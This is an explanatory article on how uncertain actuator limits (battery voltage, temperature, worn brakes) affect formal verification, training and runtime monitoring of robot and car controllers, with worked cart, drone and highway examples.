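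Even an accurate limit can become wrong as the battery drains. In the drone model of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, rotor speed at full command grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the voltage, so a drop from 4.2 to 3.7 volts slows the rotors by about 10%. Thrust grows roughly with the square of rotor speed, so the drone loses about 18% of its maximum thrust. The drone's software raises the motor commands as the voltage falls, but it can't raise them beyond 100%.

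The team gave a third policy the higher thrust cap and a smoothed voltage reading. The policy's error on the 3.84 m/s circle was 7.2 cm, compared with 8.5 cm without the reading, and it finished 20 laps in 95.2 seconds. It was also the most accurate of the three at 4.08 m/s. But in simulation, the policy tracked the circle much less accurately when the battery started at 4.2 volts and the policy received a recording from one that started at 3.7 volts.

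Temperature changes the limit more abruptly. Ségas and colleagues report that an unloaded Unitree Go2, walking at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room under the manufacturer's controller, shuts down from overheating after about two hours. A model with a constant torque limit may describe the robot well until the motors shut down and produce no torque, so a ten-minute test would not reveal the problem.

An engineer can add voltage and temperature to the model's state, but every added variable makes verification harder. A simpler option is to use one limit that holds at the lowest battery charge and highest motor temperature at which the robot may operate.

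### Is a low limit the cautious choice?

A limit set below the machine's real one is safe when the proof relies only on some suitable command existing and the machine delivers that command. Suppose the cart's real brakes deliver up to 100 N and the model allows 80 N. The proof shows that the cart can always stop within v²/4 meters with commands of up to 80 N. A controller built from this proof never commands more than 80 N, which the real brakes deliver in full, so the cart moves as predicted.

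If a fixed policy commands more than the modeled limit of 80 N, the simulator clips the command but the real brakes deliver more. The real cart then follows a different trajectory than the simulated one.

Suppose the wall is 4.2 m away, and there is a fire door between 3 and 3.5 m ahead. The cart has to stop before the wall, but it must not stop in the doorway. The policy commands 120 N until the cart is at rest. The model limits braking to 80 N, so the modeled cart stops after 4 m, past the door and short of the wall, and the verifier certifies the policy. The real brakes deliver 100 N, so the real cart stops after 3.2 m, in the doorway.

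Feedback can reduce this problem. A policy that keeps measuring its distance could ease off the brakes and roll through the doorway. But the certificate doesn't show that it would, because the verifier only examined motion with the weaker brakes.

The engineer can make the low limit safe by programming the cart to clip every command at 80 N. The real cart then moves as the model predicts, as long as its brakes can always deliver that much force. As with the drone's default thrust cap, the drawback is that the machine never uses the rest of its available force.

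### Proving the property for every limit in a range

The engineer can instead require the proof to hold for every limit the brakes might have. Suppose that limit lies somewhere between 80 and 110 N. Checking the two ends of the range is not enough:

| Brake limit | Cart stops after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 N | 4.00 m | safe |
| 90 N | 3.56 m | safe |
| 100 N | 3.20 m | in the doorway |
| 110 N | 2.91 m | safe |

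The policy fails for every limit from about 91 to 107 N. A verifier can find such failures by treating the limit as an additional unknown that stays constant during the motion, and checking the property for all values of the limit at once. If the limit can change during the motion, the proof has to allow for that.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a proof of this kind for a car on a single-lane highway. KeYmaera X is a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In the paper's model, the controlled car's emergency braking can vary during the trip, anywhere between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. The time between the controller's decisions can also vary, up to a stated bound. The proof rules out collisions for trips of any length if the car starts with enough room.

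For a car behind another, the central condition compares where the two would stop:

gap > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here L is the length of a car, v and w are the speeds of the controlled car and the car in front, b is the weakest braking the controlled car might have, and B is the strongest braking the car in front might have. If both drive at 20 m/s, with b at 3 m/s² and B at 5 m/s², the controlled car needs 66.7 m to stop and the car in front needs 40 m, so the gap must exceed 26.7 m plus a car length. If the engineer knew that both cars brake at 5 m/s², the gap would only have to exceed a car length. The gap must be larger if the controller may have to wait before its next decision.

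The weakest brakes are the worst case here because harder braking always leaves more room to the car in front. The cart has no such simple worst case because the doorway makes some shorter stops unsafe.

An engineer can also treat an actuator's shortfall as a disturbance. Brakes that deliver 90 N when the controller commands 100 N have the same effect as perfect brakes plus a 10 N push toward the wall. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, develop a barrier condition for disturbances up to a known size. The condition requires the controller to keep some control effort in reserve, and they work out how much reserve the actuator can provide in each state.

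The unstable system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, shows the trade-off. A full push can hold it up to x = 1. If the actuator may fall short by 0.1, only a push of 0.9 is guaranteed, so the controller can reliably hold the system only up to x = 0.9. At x = 1, the full push just balances the growth, so no choice of settings can create a reserve.

The general theorem is a little weaker than this example suggests, because it guarantees only that the system stays inside a slightly enlarged safe region, whose size depends on the disturbance and the chosen reserve. The paper also tests the method in a simulated cruise control with a constant disturbance of 1.2 m/s². The car kept a safe distance without exceeding its braking limit of 6 m/s². To extend the check from 2,000 sampled states to all states, the method needs an upper bound on how quickly the barrier function changes. The paper uses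 0.2, although the function changes by 1 for every meter of gap. Unless the variables were rescaled, that bound is too low, and the check does not prove the result for all states in this example.

Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, let the controller estimate unknown parameters while it runs, including how strongly the actuators affect the motion. The method computes a bound on the estimation error and uses it to tighten the safety condition. They prove that the system stays safe under the input limits. All of these guarantees depend on the assumed ranges. If the proof covers brake limits from 80 to 110 N and worn pads lower the limit to 70 N, the proof no longer applies.

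### Training for uncertain limits

Varying motor properties during training makes a policy more likely to work on the real robot, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) randomizes motor strength, delay, and the joint controllers' stiffness and damping. One method that Cha and colleagues tested on the humanoid TOCABI multiplied the commanded torques by factors between 0.8 and 1.2 during training.

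To prepare a policy for a wrong torque limit, training has to vary the limit itself, not just the motor's strength. A motor at 80% strength delivers less torque than commanded, even when the command is small, and the policy can compensate by commanding more. A lower limit affects only large commands, and commanding more doesn't help. Miller and colleagues did not vary the limit for Spot.

Training also maximizes average reward, so the resulting policy may fail on the weakest motors. Suppose each simulated cart has a brake limit drawn uniformly between 80 and 120 N, and the policy starts full braking 3.9 m from the wall. The carts with the weakest brakes hit the wall, which happens in about 5% of episodes. Training will still favor braking this late if the extra reward in the other 95% outweighs the crashes.

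Cha and colleagues used a small neural network to compute the joint disturbances that worked best on TOCABI. They gave the network new random weights at the start of each episode, so the policy had to cope with many different disturbances. They reason that every simulator error is equivalent to some missing or additional torque at the joints. Ordinary randomization can produce only the errors that the simulator's equations can express. In a 2026 extension of the study, they cite effects that simplified actuator models leave out, such as the uneven pull of a motor's magnets and lag in the gearbox. Random networks can produce a wider range of errors, possibly including something like a missing torque limit, but none of these is guaranteed to resemble the real error.

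Tests in simulation also don't reliably predict how such a policy will perform on hardware. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the simulated joints after training, every policy trained with ordinary randomization lost its balance, while every policy trained with random forces walked. But on the real robot, ordinary randomization did better than random forces.

In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues first trained a neural network in a simulator where its own car's brakes always worked at full strength and the car in front rarely braked hard. They then tested it 1,000 times with the front car braking hard and its own brakes at their guaranteed minimum strength, and it crashed 996 times. The weaker brakes were only one cause, since the network had also seen few emergencies and a narrow range of starting positions in training.

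A second network was trained with frequent emergency braking by other cars, this time with the controlled car's brakes at full strength in both training and testing. It had no crashes in 1,000 tests. A verifier then found 11,059 regions of states in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with the front car braking hard.

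### Monitoring the machine while it runs

Prebet and colleagues used their proof to derive a formula for a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the proof allows the network's chosen action. If it doesn't, one version of the monitor replaces the action with emergency braking, and another picks the network's next preference among the allowed actions. With either version, the first network's crashes under weak brakes fell from 996 in 1,000 to zero. The monitor is guaranteed to prevent crashes as long as the brakes deliver at least the assumed minimum and the rest of the model is correct.

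A monitor can also compare the machine's motion with the model. This proved difficult because the simulator supplied with the highway case study did not match the specification that the proof was based on. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car traveling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting with direct braking before training their networks, but the simulator still always braked at full strength, although the specification allows less, and it sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

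The monitor that picks among allowed actions is supposed to intervene only while the observed motion matches the model. With this simulator, that rule would have left it inactive in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the car was still in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. This kept the monitor active but meant it could no longer detect every departure from the model.

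The simulator had another error. In 221 of the second network's crash cases, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which had been proved safe. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps. Prebet and colleagues treated their formal model as correct throughout because it followed the specification, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong.

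Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, developed a monitor that checks a barrier function while the system runs. At each step, it computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time under any input within known bounds. It then checks whether the barrier function is valid there. They tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one barrier function, an offline verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100-millisecond control step.

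This monitor can detect a faulty barrier function, but it relies on the actuator limits it is given. A low limit is the dangerous choice here, because thrusters stronger than the stated limit can push the satellite out of the region the monitor has checked. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a fail-safe may not act in time when a system is already close to the edge of its safe set.

The same is true of a monitor that compares motion with the model. Suppose the cart's model has a brake limit of 80 N, but the pads have worn and the brakes can deliver only 60 N. Braking at 30 N produces the same motion in either case, so the monitor has nothing to detect. The controller first commands 80 N when the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the cart is moving at 3.85 m/s instead of the predicted 3.80. An accurate speed sensor could reveal the difference, but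 by then the cart is 3.6 m from the wall and needs about 5 m to stop. It hits the wall at 2 m/s. To find the fault in time, the operator would have to test the brakes at full force in an open space.
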